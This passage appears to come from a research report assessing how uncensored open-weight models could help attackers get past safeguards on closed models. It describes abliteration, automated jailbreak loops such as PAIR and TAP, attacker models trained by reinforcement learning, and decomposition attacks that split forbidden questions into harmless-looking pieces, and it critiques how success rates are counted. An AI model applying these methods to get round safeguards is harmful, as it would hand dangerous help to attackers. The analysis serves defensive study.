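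CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from four months earlier on hacking, a shorter lag than its six months overall. Yet it scored barely half as much as GPT-5.5 on the browser test, because closed models had improved so sharply that spring. Similarly, Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind on general ability when its weights came out, but it did much worse in the joint British and American hacking test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives its overall score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

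Defenders can use the lag in months to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare. An attacker deciding whether a closed model is worth the effort would care more about the difference in scores, which still leaves plenty to gain in hacking and programming, and less in answering science questions. There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites the nonprofit SaferAI, which put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology.

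### Whether uncensored versions are as good

All these scores are for models with their refusal training intact, because CAISI tested no abliterated versions. The experiments on abliteration suggest that a careful edit would lower scores on short tests by a few points at most, but they don't show how it would affect performance on long tasks.

Some hacking work hardly requires an uncensored model, because the original model doesn't refuse it. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that simply asked it to build a working attack on a piece of software. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task but did it after a few more tries.

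GLM-5.3 is a more recent example. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of those techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. Stokel-Walker reports that, in other tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 built attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, once its refusals were removed, complied with every harmful request. Those two results come from separate tests, so they don't show that the version without refusals could still build the browser attacks as often.

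Most uncensored models in circulation are much weaker than GLM-5.3. Garcia and colleagues found that 41% of the models they counted had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. CAISI, by contrast, ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. A typical uncensored model is therefore further behind the closed models than the figures for the leading open-weight models suggest. An attacker who can rent data-centre hardware has better options, including the abliterated GLM-5.3 and a version of Kimi K3.1 that its creator calls unrestricted.

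### What people do with them

Downloads are a weak measure of use. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face counts them by repository, not by person, and that someone who runs a model on rented machines may download it again each time. Downloads can also understate use, since a business can download a model once and serve thousands of customers. The title of Düzgün's article refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but that figure is based on 2,428 downloads, and it's unclear how many of those led to an infected computer.

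The software that people build on uncensored models is better evidence of their purposes. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 such applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve good or bad ends. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, followed by security tools and document processing at 16% each. Most of these projects have attracted little interest. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a "like", an average of about seven each.

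Lin and colleagues also identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, for purposes such as erotic role-play, hacking and writing malicious code. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 listings that involved uncensored models, as well as experienced members who taught newcomers to build their own alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots.

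In nearly all of this activity, people use an uncensored model in place of a closed one. The same is true of a case NPR reports from the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, in which a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. Nobody appears to have verified the claim. The evidence of harm from image models is much better. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

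In discussing decomposition attacks, Brown and colleagues cite two other cases: the explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 and a scheme involving fraudulent job applications. In both, people asked a chatbot for help in parts that each looked harmless, but neither case is evidence that anyone used an uncensored model.

OpenAI has described attackers who use several models, but it doesn't say whether any of the models other than its own were uncensored. Some commercial services make it easy to combine closed and uncensored models. Garcia and colleagues describe one that sells access to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside its own uncensored models, so a customer could use both kinds without downloading anything. The service might be the only party with a record of the customer's use of both.

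None of these cases shows a criminal using an uncensored model against a closed model's safeguards. The closest is a demonstration that Sokhansanj mentions, in which researchers had an uncensored model write basic ransomware and then had a more capable, guarded model improve it.

Such attacks could be common and still leave few documented cases. Developers can report only the misuse they detect, and a jailbreak looks much the same to them whether a person or an uncensored model wrote it.

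Criminal forums are a little more informative, because people discuss their methods there whether or not a company has caught them. NPR describes an exchange, found by the security company Alice, in which a user asked for ways to get around an AI model's safeguards to make scam calls. Another user recommended a tool for removing refusals from open-weight models. The advice was probably sound, because scam calls don't require the most capable model available. Attackers who do need one may be fewer and less likely to ask for help on a forum.

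## Experiments in which one model tries to jailbreak another

Experiments are much easier to find than criminal cases. Researchers have had one model try to jailbreak another many thousands of times, mostly to test safeguards, and they call this automated red-teaming. Their success rates range from under 1% to 97%. Part of that variation comes from the models involved, and much of the rest comes from how researchers count successes.

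### Attacker, target and judge

In a typical experiment, the researchers give the attacker model instructions and a harmful request that the target would normally refuse. After each message, a judge, usually a third model, scores the target's reply by how fully it satisfies the request. The attacker receives the reply and the score, and keeps trying until the judge accepts a reply or the attempts run out.

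The judge's scores steer the attack, but the judge's ability matters less than one might expect. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) kept the attacker the same and swapped in judges of different ability. With 25 attempts per request, the share of requests with at least one success hardly changed, though a better judge was more likely to rank a real success highest. Someone with a poor judge would therefore get the harmful answer about as often, but mixed in with two dozen other replies. Picking it out would be difficult because most dangerous instructions are hard to check, especially for a person who is asking because they don't know the answer.

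### From automated testing to PAIR and TAP

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of training one language model to attack another to 2022 work by Perez and colleagues, who rewarded the attacker when a classifier rated the target's reply as toxic. The following year, other researchers used automated search to find strings of characters that made models comply. Those strings tend to be gibberish, so a filter for unnatural text can catch them. The search also usually needs access to the target's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have. According to *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the search takes a lot of computation, and the strings it finds work poorly on other models.

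PAIR and TAP both appeared in late 2023. They work on closed models because the attacker only has to send messages and read replies. In PAIR, the attacker model reads the target's latest reply, rewrites its message and tries again, in several parallel runs. TAP produces several versions of the message at each step, discards the weak ones and works from the rest, so its attempts form a tree. Both methods write messages in ordinary prose and send each one in a new conversation. Some later methods instead build up to the request over many turns.

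Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field and counted 116 distinct jailbreak attacks. They put PAIR and TAP in a group whose common weaknesses include needing many queries or a lot of computing power, and having limited success when transferred to well-guarded models.

Models with thorough refusal training tend to refuse to write jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues explain that researchers therefore used attackers with very little of this training, such as Vicuna-13B and Mixtral 8x7B. This limited the experiments to existing lightly guarded models. It also made attackers hard to compare, since a low score could reflect either a lack of skill or a tendency to refuse. Removing the refusals from a stronger open-weight model avoids both problems.

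### Four reasoning models against nine targets

The best-known result comes from attackers that still had their refusal training. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver used four reasoning models as attackers. These models write out a plan, which the target never sees, before they reply. Each attacker received general instructions and one of 70 harmful requests, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets without further help. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

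The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. But a request counted as a success if any pairing of attacker and target produced even one reply with the top score, and each request led to 36 conversations and 360 replies. The results for individual models vary much more.

| Model | Role | Requests with a top-scoring reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker, on any of nine targets | 63 of 70 (90%) |
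| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 61 (87%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 50 (71%) |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 9 (12.86%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target, of any of four attackers | 63 (90%) |
| GPT-4o | Target | 43 (61%) |
| o4-mini | Target | 24 (34%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2 (2.86%) |

These figures also make the attackers look more successful, because each attacker had nine targets to try and each target faced four attackers. Few individual replies were successes: even for cybercrime requests, the category with the most successes, only 7.89% of replies got the top score.

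An attacker usually wants a particular closed model, so the lower half of the table is more relevant. An attacker who wanted Claude 4 Sonnet would have got two answers out of 70. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 9.8% in the preprint of the same title (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025).

Refusal training limited some of the attackers. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had carried out a jailbreak and stopped, citing ethical limits. Gemini usually stopped after one good answer, often thanking the target. Qwen3 had different problems. It tended to reveal its plan to the target, and in some conversations it confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. An uncensored DeepSeek-R1 would presumably have continued collecting answers, as Grok 3 Mini did, but removing refusals wouldn't obviously stop Qwen3 from revealing its plans.

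Hagendorff and colleagues also ran two controls. When they put the requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3, the weakest target, gave top-scoring answers to only about 4%. They then used DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker, because it rarely refuses and isn't a reasoning model. Only four of 900 replies got the top score, which shows that a model can be willing to attack and still do it poorly. They concluded that reasoning is essential for a high success rate, but the evidence for that is thin. The control covered one model and ten requests, and its conversations averaged 0.885 on the harm scale, higher than the 0.55 for Qwen3, which is a reasoning model.

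The paper describes this kind of jailbreaking as accessible to non-experts, but some human skill went into the attackers' instructions. The researchers refined them through extensive testing, and an attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target didn't seem able to do it. A non-expert would need a copy of the instructions, which the researchers have not published. The attack was also quite easy to weaken. Adding a fixed safety reminder to every message cut DeepSeek-R1's top-scoring replies to five in 900, though nobody measured how much less helpful the reminder made the targets.

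### How much depends on the counting

Chouldechova and colleagues' warning that published attack success rates are often not comparable applies especially to experiments with attacker models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and graded the replies in three ways. PAIR's success rate on Llama 2 was 88% when any reply containing none of a list of stock refusal phrases counted as a success, 60% by a second method, and 8% when a model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing.

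The gap was even wider for another attack, which averaged 96% by the phrase list and 2.7% by the stricter judge. Nguyen and colleagues read one target's 50 replies and found that 31 merely restated the request in English.

They also showed that repetition alone can get past a model's refusals. Llama 2 refused all 50 requests when asked once. When they repeated each request 100 times in exactly the same words, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% by the phrase list and from 0% to 50% by the stricter judge, although some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject. Researchers who give an attacker model many attempts should therefore try the plain request just as many times, or they will attribute to the attacker model successes that repetition alone would have produced.

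A subtler problem arises when a loop stops as soon as the judge model accepts a reply. The judge can score the same reply differently on different occasions, and, as Feng and colleagues point out, such a loop tends to stop on the judge's mistakes. The reported success rate is then too high, especially if the same judge makes the final count.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much an automated judge can overcount successful jailbreaks. A fast scorer guided the attacks, and five models from different companies then reviewed every reply it had flagged as a success. At least four of the five had to agree that the attack had worked. When PAIR attacked Claude Opus 4.8, only 15.5% of the flagged replies passed this review. Judges can also miss real successes. In a small sample that Franco read by hand, about a fifth of the confirmed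 jailbreaks opened with what looked like a refusal or a caveat and then supplied the harmful content. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases would have counted many of those as refusals.

### The capability gap and the scaling curve

Panfilov and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of attackers. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion weights, and used them to attack 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This gave more than 600 pairings. The attackers used PAIR, TAP and two other published methods, though not every method in every pairing, and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers kept the best method's result for each pairing. A judge that played no part in the attacks decided which ones succeeded. The more than 150 pairings with closed targets cost $2,000 in fees, or less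 than $14 each.

Removing the refusals took about 1,500 harmful examples. It changed the attackers' scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 4 points, but their scores for following instructions fell by as much as 18 points. Some attackers also answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a message to get the target to answer it, and the researchers had to train them further on ordinary instructions to correct this. Downloaded uncensored models may have the same fault.

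More capable attackers did better, almost in a straight line with their MMLU-Pro scores. More capable targets were harder to break, and success fell off steeply once the target's score passed the attacker's. Panfilov and colleagues combined the two trends in a formula for the success rate *p*:

logit(*p*) = *k* × gap + *b*

The gap is logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where *a* and *t* are the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores as fractions, and logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). This stretches the scale near its ends, so an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 counts for more than one from 0.50 to 0.60. That makes sense if the last few questions on a test are the hardest. The slope *k* determines how fast success changes with the gap, and *b* sets the success rate when the two models have equal scores. Across the targets, the median *k* was 1.73 and the median *b* was −0.79.

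Suppose that a closed model scores 0.85. The formula gives these predictions for attackers of different strengths.

| Attacker's score | Gap | *k* × gap + *b* | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | −1.25 | −2.94 | 5% |
| 0.80 | −0.35 | −1.39 | 20% |
| 0.85 | 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 50% |

An attacker who replaced an old uncensored model scoring 0.62 with a newer one scoring 0.80 would go from about one success in twenty requests to one in five. If the formula is right, a closed model that stays in service becomes easier to jailbreak as better open-weight models come out, and attackers succeed less often when its developer replaces it with a more capable one. If attacking and target models improve at the same rate on the logit scale, the success rate stays the same.

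Panfilov and colleagues model a human tester as an attacker who scores 0.898 on a test of academic knowledge, and predict that people will have less and less success jailbreaking future models. This forecast depends heavily on the assumption that such a test measures a person's talent for jailbreaking, which seems doubtful.

### Where the curve may fail

The formula's curve, fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family, closely matched the success rates on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. When the researchers repeated the PAIR attacks with a different set of requests, all the attackers succeeded more often, but the curve kept its general shape. The shape is therefore probably more reliable than any particular percentage.

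Four targets, the three Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 was so cautious that it also refused harmless requests, and that the makers of the Llama 3 model had trained it against jailbreaks. Later Llama models followed the general trend again. A developer can evidently make a model harder to jailbreak than its ability alone would suggest, sometimes by making it less useful. The median values of *k* and *b* exclude these four models, so they describe targets with ordinary protection and would overstate the danger to an unusually well-protected one.

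The attackers are also old. The strongest scored 0.62, so every row of the table except the top one extrapolates beyond the experiment. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by only a few months in general ability, so an attacker today could start from one of the lower rows. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. Checking may be hard because once most leading models score near the top of a test, small errors in the scores cause large errors in the gap between models.

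MMLU-Pro scores are only a proxy for how skilled an attacker is and how well a target is defended. The attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in the social sciences, such as psychology, and less strongly with their scores in physics or engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that a good attacker needs some understanding of people. But capable models do well in nearly every subject, so it is difficult to tell which kind of knowledge helps an attacker succeed. Weak attackers also lost points because an attempt counted as a failure if the model didn't put its message in the required format.

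The experiment measured whether the target model gave a harmful answer. It wasn't designed to test the classifiers and account bans that someone attacking a closed model may also face.

### Training a model to attack

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that training could turn a weak model into a strong attacker without changing its benchmark score, and that their formula would not account for this. In 2025 they could still say that attackers trained against one target often did poorly against newer ones, but work from 2026 makes such training the most serious objection to the curve.

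Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, trained small open-weight models to attack GPT-4.1, a closed model. They used reinforcement learning, in which the attacker tries many messages and the training strengthens whatever led to success. They also tested ordinary and uncensored models as attackers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that GPT-4.1 answered when attacked by different versions of one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Each cell gives results for two standard sets of requests.

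| Version of the attacker | One message | Up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with refusal training | 23 / 33 | 59 / 60 |
| Refusals removed | 23 / 26 | 53 / 55 |
| Trained to attack | 79 / 80 | 90 / 91 |

Removing Qwen2.5-14B's refusals didn't make it a better attacker. The original did at least as well as the uncensored version. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that removing refusals is necessary but not enough to make a good attacker, though their own results suggest that it isn't always necessary. The original model seems to have rarely refused to write jailbreaks in the first place.

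By contrast, the newer Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, succeeded on almost none of the requests before training. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that reasoning models often recognise the task and hold back. After training, it succeeded on 71% to 79% of the requests with a single message. An attacker therefore gains more from removing a model's refusals when that model readily refuses to help with attacks, which isn't the same as readily refusing other harmful requests.

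Other uncensored attackers did worse. An abliterated Llama model with 8 billion weights succeeded on 11% to 14% of requests. A version of GPT-4o that had lost its refusals through fine-tuning succeeded on about 12%, although GPT-4o is far more capable than Qwen2.5-14B. This casts doubt on the idea that general ability makes a good attacker. The same version of GPT-4o reached 36% to 46% when given a published multi-turn method to follow, which suggests that an attacker model's instructions can matter as much as the model. Hagendorff and colleagues also found this when they tried a brief instruction.

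Other studies also found that training makes a large difference. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from April, started with a model that had gone through refusal training and still turned it into an effective attacker. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) reports that training raised an attacker's success rate from 1.7% to 67.0% on very difficult tasks in which it tries to jailbreak another AI agent. The average number of attempts before a success fell from 52.3 to 1.3. Such an attacker would leave far fewer failed attempts in an account's history for a developer to notice.

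Feng and colleagues tested the most recent targets. Their attacker is a Qwen2.5 model with only 7 billion weights, which decides after each reply whether it has succeeded or should continue. After training only against a small Llama model, it succeeded on 76% of requests against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger open-weight model, in a single attempt of about three turns. That training was not enough against the strongest targets, so the researchers trained a separate attacker against each of GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight gpt-oss-120B. These attackers succeeded on an average of 59.6% of requests in one attempt.

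An average over four targets could hide a very resistant one, particularly when one of the four is an open-weight model. Even so, the average is high for a small, old attacker, and much higher than expected from the scaling curve. The need to practise on the real target helps developers of closed models, because practising on GPT-6 Astra means holding a great many suspicious conversations with OpenAI's own service.

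Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their trained attacker settled into a narrow set of approaches, and a developer can train a model to resist approaches that recur. They tried this by training an attacker and a defender in alternation. The defender, a small Qwen model, went from answering 18.8% of one set of harmful requests to 4.7%, with no loss of general knowledge. Against a collection of older jailbreaks, which the trained attacker hadn't imitated, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger effort that also pits an attacker and a defender against each other. Its reported tests mostly concern prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that the target reads while working for somebody else.

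### Uncensored attackers against recent Claude models

None of these trained attackers began as an uncensored model. Franco, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran the experiment that most closely resembles the attack this report is about. In it, abliterated Qwen models of 32 and 27 billion weights attacked three recent closed models from Anthropic. The experiment used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to cybersecurity. The table gives the percentage of attempts that at least four of the five judges confirmed as jailbreaks. A whole TAP search, which consists of many messages, counts as one attempt.

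| Method | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| A single persuasive message | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Fixed disguises, with no feedback | 0.2 | 0.04 | Not tested |

The bottom row gives some idea of how much an attacker model that reads the replies helps. Franco tried six fixed disguises on every request, and 80 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. Even if each success was for a different request, the disguises together worked on only about 1% of the requests, compared with 8.5% for TAP. A person could also read the replies and rewrite the messages, and Panfilov and colleagues cite research in which the best attacker models did about as well as experienced human testers. The attacker model therefore mainly saves labour, and testing 7,826 requests by hand would take a great deal of it.

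Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks less well than the older Fable 5. Part of the reason may be that Franco used the newer Qwen model as the attacker only against Fable 5.1. Franco doubts that this explains the whole difference, since the success rate of the single persuasive message rose about eighteenfold while TAP's less than doubled. Fable 5 also gave no reply to 44% of the attempts. When the models did reply, TAP succeeded roughly 10% of the time on both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The missing replies matter to a developer who wants to know why a model is resisting attacks, but they are still failures for the attacker.

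Franco's rates are far below the 59.6% that Feng and colleagues report, but the two studies differ in so many ways that it's hard to say why. Franco's attackers had no special training, the targets and requests were different, and Franco's panel was probably stricter than Feng and colleagues' single classifier. If the panel had needed to be unanimous, the combined rate for TAP and the persuasive message would have fallen from 5.8% to 1.4% on Opus 4.8, and from 8.2% to 4.1% on Fable 5.1. Franco also left out the protections that surround a model in actual use, such as output filters and monitoring, and expects that they would lower the rates further.

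Success rates varied by topic, which the averages don't show. On cybersecurity requests, TAP broke Opus 4.8 in 11.4% of attempts, but Fable 5 in 0.6% and Fable 5.1 in 1.1%. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where TAP and the persuasive message together succeeded 45.6% of the time. Franco didn't compare the answers with what the attacker models could have written unaided, so the experiment doesn't measure uplift. But closed models have their largest lead over open-weight ones in hacking, where attacks on the two newer models rarely succeeded. Anyone who wants advice on manipulating people can probably get it directly from the uncensored model that writes the jailbreaks.

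## Experiments that combine an uncensored model with a guarded one

A decomposition attack can succeed without the target model giving any answer that its developer wanted it to withhold, whereas a jailbreak requires such an answer. For example, a bakery's AI assistant can obey its rules in every reply, and a rival may still end up with the bakery's secret recipe.

### Permitted answers and a forbidden result

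Jones and colleagues observe that many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. In their security-flaw experiment, Claude 3 Opus did the hard part, writing a secure program, and a weaker model only had to add the flaw. They conclude that attackers could misuse a model in this way even if nobody could jailbreak it.

A person chose that split in advance. Other tasks have no obvious split, so Jones and colleagues also let the weaker model choose what to ask the closed model. The weaker model wrote three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the closed model solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions as worked examples for the original task. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 11% of the time alone and 22% of the time with examples from Opus. The smaller Mistral 7B went from 2% to 5%. Opus alone succeeded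 about 1% of the time.

Claude had written the tasks and GPT-4 judged those results, so security professionals were not involved in either step. In an experiment with images, an open-weight image model edited pictures from the closed DALL-E 3 to make them explicit. The researchers marked the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one. For requests involving people in unusual settings, the two models together produced an acceptable image 30% of the time, while neither got above 2% alone.

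Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define the difference from jailbreaking more formally by distinguishing two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" wants the model to produce a forbidden output, so anyone can check for success by reading the output. An "inferential adversary" wants to learn something, and succeeds by knowing more than before. Nobody can judge that success from one reply, because the same reply might be useless to one person and give another the last piece of information they need.

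Refusing every possible piece isn't practical because ordinary users ask for the same pieces, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*.

People can divide a request by hand, as some appear to have done in real cases, but this becomes tedious when each question depends on the last answer. The uncensored model can do it instead. In the attack that Glukhov and colleagues tested, the attacker model writes a batch of questions, notes whatever is useful in the replies, and reads its notes before writing the next batch. At the end, it uses the notes to answer the forbidden question.

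### Whether the splitting does the work

Jones and colleagues tested whether breaking a problem into steps helps the weaker model even without the closed one, by having a single model do every part of the work. Mixtral scored 9% on the hacking scripts when it wrote and solved the related tasks itself, slightly less than the 11% it scored with no splitting. The improvement to 22% therefore came from Opus.

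Brown and colleagues found that when a closed model was willing to answer a question directly, splitting the question into pieces produced fewer correct answers than asking it whole. Some of the context is presumably lost, and a weak model has to combine the answers. An attacker therefore has reason to split a question only when the closed model would refuse to answer it whole. On such questions, accuracy rose with the number of pieces.

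### The score a guesser would get

Brown and colleagues ran their main test on the 50 biology questions they had filtered to be hard for weak models and likely to be refused by guarded ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that seldom refuses, split the questions and reassembled the answers. Each attack could call the closed model up to twelve times per question. The questions were multiple-choice, so they were easy to mark, but a model could get some right by luck. The table shows the results for GPT-5 beside two scores an attacker could get without it.

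| Approach | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Asking GPT-5 directly | 1.3% |
| Jailbreaking GPT-5 with PAIR | 13.3% |
| Guessing among four choices | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B in every role, without GPT-5 | 28–33% |
| Decomposition, using an existing method | 45.3% |
| Decomposition, with a model trained to split questions | 50.6% |

GPT-5 scored far below chance when asked directly because refusals counted as wrong answers. The PAIR attack raised its score tenfold, but the score was still below chance. The decomposition attack scored 49 points higher than direct questioning, but random guessing would have produced nearly half of that gain.

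Uplift, the attack's score minus the weak model's own, avoids this mistake. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 30% alone, so GPT-5 added roughly 20 points. But uplift understates how much the attacker learned, because guessing already gets a quarter of the answers right and leaves fewer to gain. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, a model that scores 30% knows about 7% of the answers, and one that scores 50.6% knows about 34%. These estimates are crude, because a model can also rule out some of the choices without knowing the answer.

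For the last row of the table, Brown and colleagues added a training step. They had o3-mini, a closed model, split 700 harmless questions, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the results. The questions gave o3-mini no reason to refuse, but the training also improved results on harmful questions. Without a closed model, the trained model did no better than the original, so it had apparently learned to ask better questions rather than give better answers. However, the improvement on GPT-5 was fewer than three questions out of 50, which could easily be chance.

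Decomposition had its clearest advantage over jailbreaks on models that refused a lot. Against OpenAI's o3, it scored 69%, compared with 57% for the best of four jailbreaks. On o3-mini, a jailbreak scored 86% and decomposition 81%. An attacker can also combine the two by jailbreaking the closed model only when it refuses one of the pieces. In a test with an easier set of 126 questions and a small Llama model as the target, this raised the score from 84% to 87%. Adding jailbreaks would also make the attack easier to detect, because filters catch them more easily than harmless-looking pieces.

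Decomposition also did better than PAIR in the earlier experiment by Glukhov and colleagues, which used a finer measure than right or wrong. They recorded how much probability the attacker model gave to the correct choice before the attack, *p*, and afterwards, *q*, and scored the attack as

*q* × log(*q*/*p*).

The logarithm makes the score depend on the relative increase in confidence. Multiplying by *q* stops an attack from scoring well when the attacker model is still almost certainly wrong. Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first scores 1.98 and the second 0.02.

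With Mistral 7B as the attacker model, decomposition averaged 0.95 on biology questions and PAIR averaged 0.43. A model that started from a blind guess among four choices would score 0.95 by becoming about 81% confident of the right answer, and 0.43 by becoming about 55% confident. Decomposition also set off the filters around the target about a third as often as PAIR did. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that decomposition does better because every reply can contribute something, whereas PAIR needs one message that gets past the filters and brings back a clear answer. Decomposition did better in all four comparisons, though the difference in one of them, on chemistry, was well within chance.

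Brown and colleagues object that closed models don't normally refuse questions like these. Two versions of Claude answered more than 99.9% of the full set from which Glukhov and colleagues drew their questions. The filters that blocked the questions were part of the experiment, so a real attacker could often have got answers by asking the closed model directly.

### Open-weight models that need less help

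Brown and colleagues used small models to select the 50 questions, which were hard for those models but not for every open-weight model. They also ran the attack with four much larger open-weight models, splitting each question into six pieces without training a model to do the splitting. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
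|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Kimi K2 | 50 | 76 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |

Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% without help, while the small model from the same family scored 51% with help from GPT-5. On these questions, an attacker with a small model would gain more by downloading a bigger one than by consulting GPT-5. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5 but gained 12 points from Gemini.

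Llama seems to have benefited most, but both Llama and Kimi scored low alone partly because they refused some of the questions. An attacker would remove those refusals first. The uncensored versions would presumably score higher alone, leaving less for the closed model to add. Llama's gains of 37 and 47 points are therefore a poor guide to what its uncensored version would gain.

Uplift was smaller for hacking than for biology, even with the small model. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to closed models refusing fewer of the hacking questions. They had only 15 such questions, too few to conclude much more.

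### When the closed model refuses some of the pieces

A guarded model may detect a problem even in a harmless-looking piece. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this hampers the attack. An abliterated Qwen model with 14 billion weights split each of 600 harmful goals into five questions and later combined the answers. Only the model that answered the questions varied. Four AI judges compared the combined results in pairs and chose the one more useful for the harmful goal.

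The eight answering models gave about 90% of their answers without any refusal. GPT-5.2 refused outright 1.8% of the time, but 19.2% of its answers were partial refusals, which withhold only some of the content. DeepSeek-Chat refused outright 11.1% of the time and partially 5% of the time. The results from GPT-5.2 did well in the comparisons and those from DeepSeek-Chat did less well, probably because after an outright refusal the uncensored model has to supply the missing content itself.

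If refusals were random, DeepSeek-Chat would refuse to give at least one of the five answers for about 44% of the goals, and GPT-5.2 for about 9%. Both figures are likely too high, because refusals probably cluster on the most harmful goals. Training a model to give cautious partial answers may please ordinary users but do little to stop this kind of attack.

Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger answering models could produce more useful results. But the comparisons only ranked the answering models against each other and included nothing the abliterated model wrote alone, so they can't show uplift. Some judges often disagreed, and no human experts checked their choices.

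Liao and colleagues support the pattern with a theorem. Imagine an ideal model that has learned its training data perfectly, and let *R*\* be the probability that its answers to *k* permitted questions combine into something forbidden. Let *R* be the same probability for a real model. Then

|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2),

where Δ measures how far the real model's answers to permitted questions differ from the ideal model's, on average. As models improve, Δ shrinks and *R* has to approach *R*\*. The theorem doesn't say that the danger always grows. If the training data don't contain the ingredients, *R*\* is low and a better model is no more dangerous.

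The limit is also very loose. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with five questions the limit is informative only if Δ is below 0.4. Δ covers the whole answer, so for an answer of 300 tokens this allows a difference of about 0.0013 per token, and real models probably differ by much more. The theorem explains why the danger might grow with ability, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

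In one such experiment, Liao and colleagues took 100 sets of harmless how-to instructions, broke them into separate facts, and trained small models on text that contained the facts but not the instructions. Larger models gave the missing instructions a higher probability than smaller ones did.

Splitting also works on AI agents, which operate software instead of just answering questions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested seven agents on harmful tasks already divided into harmless-looking parts. All seven completed substantially more of the divided tasks than of the undivided versions. They refused between 1.8% and 6.2% of the divided tasks, and most failures happened because they couldn't operate the services correctly. Because the tasks were divided in advance, the tests don't show whether an uncensored model could have divided them.

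### Consulting a closed model during the work

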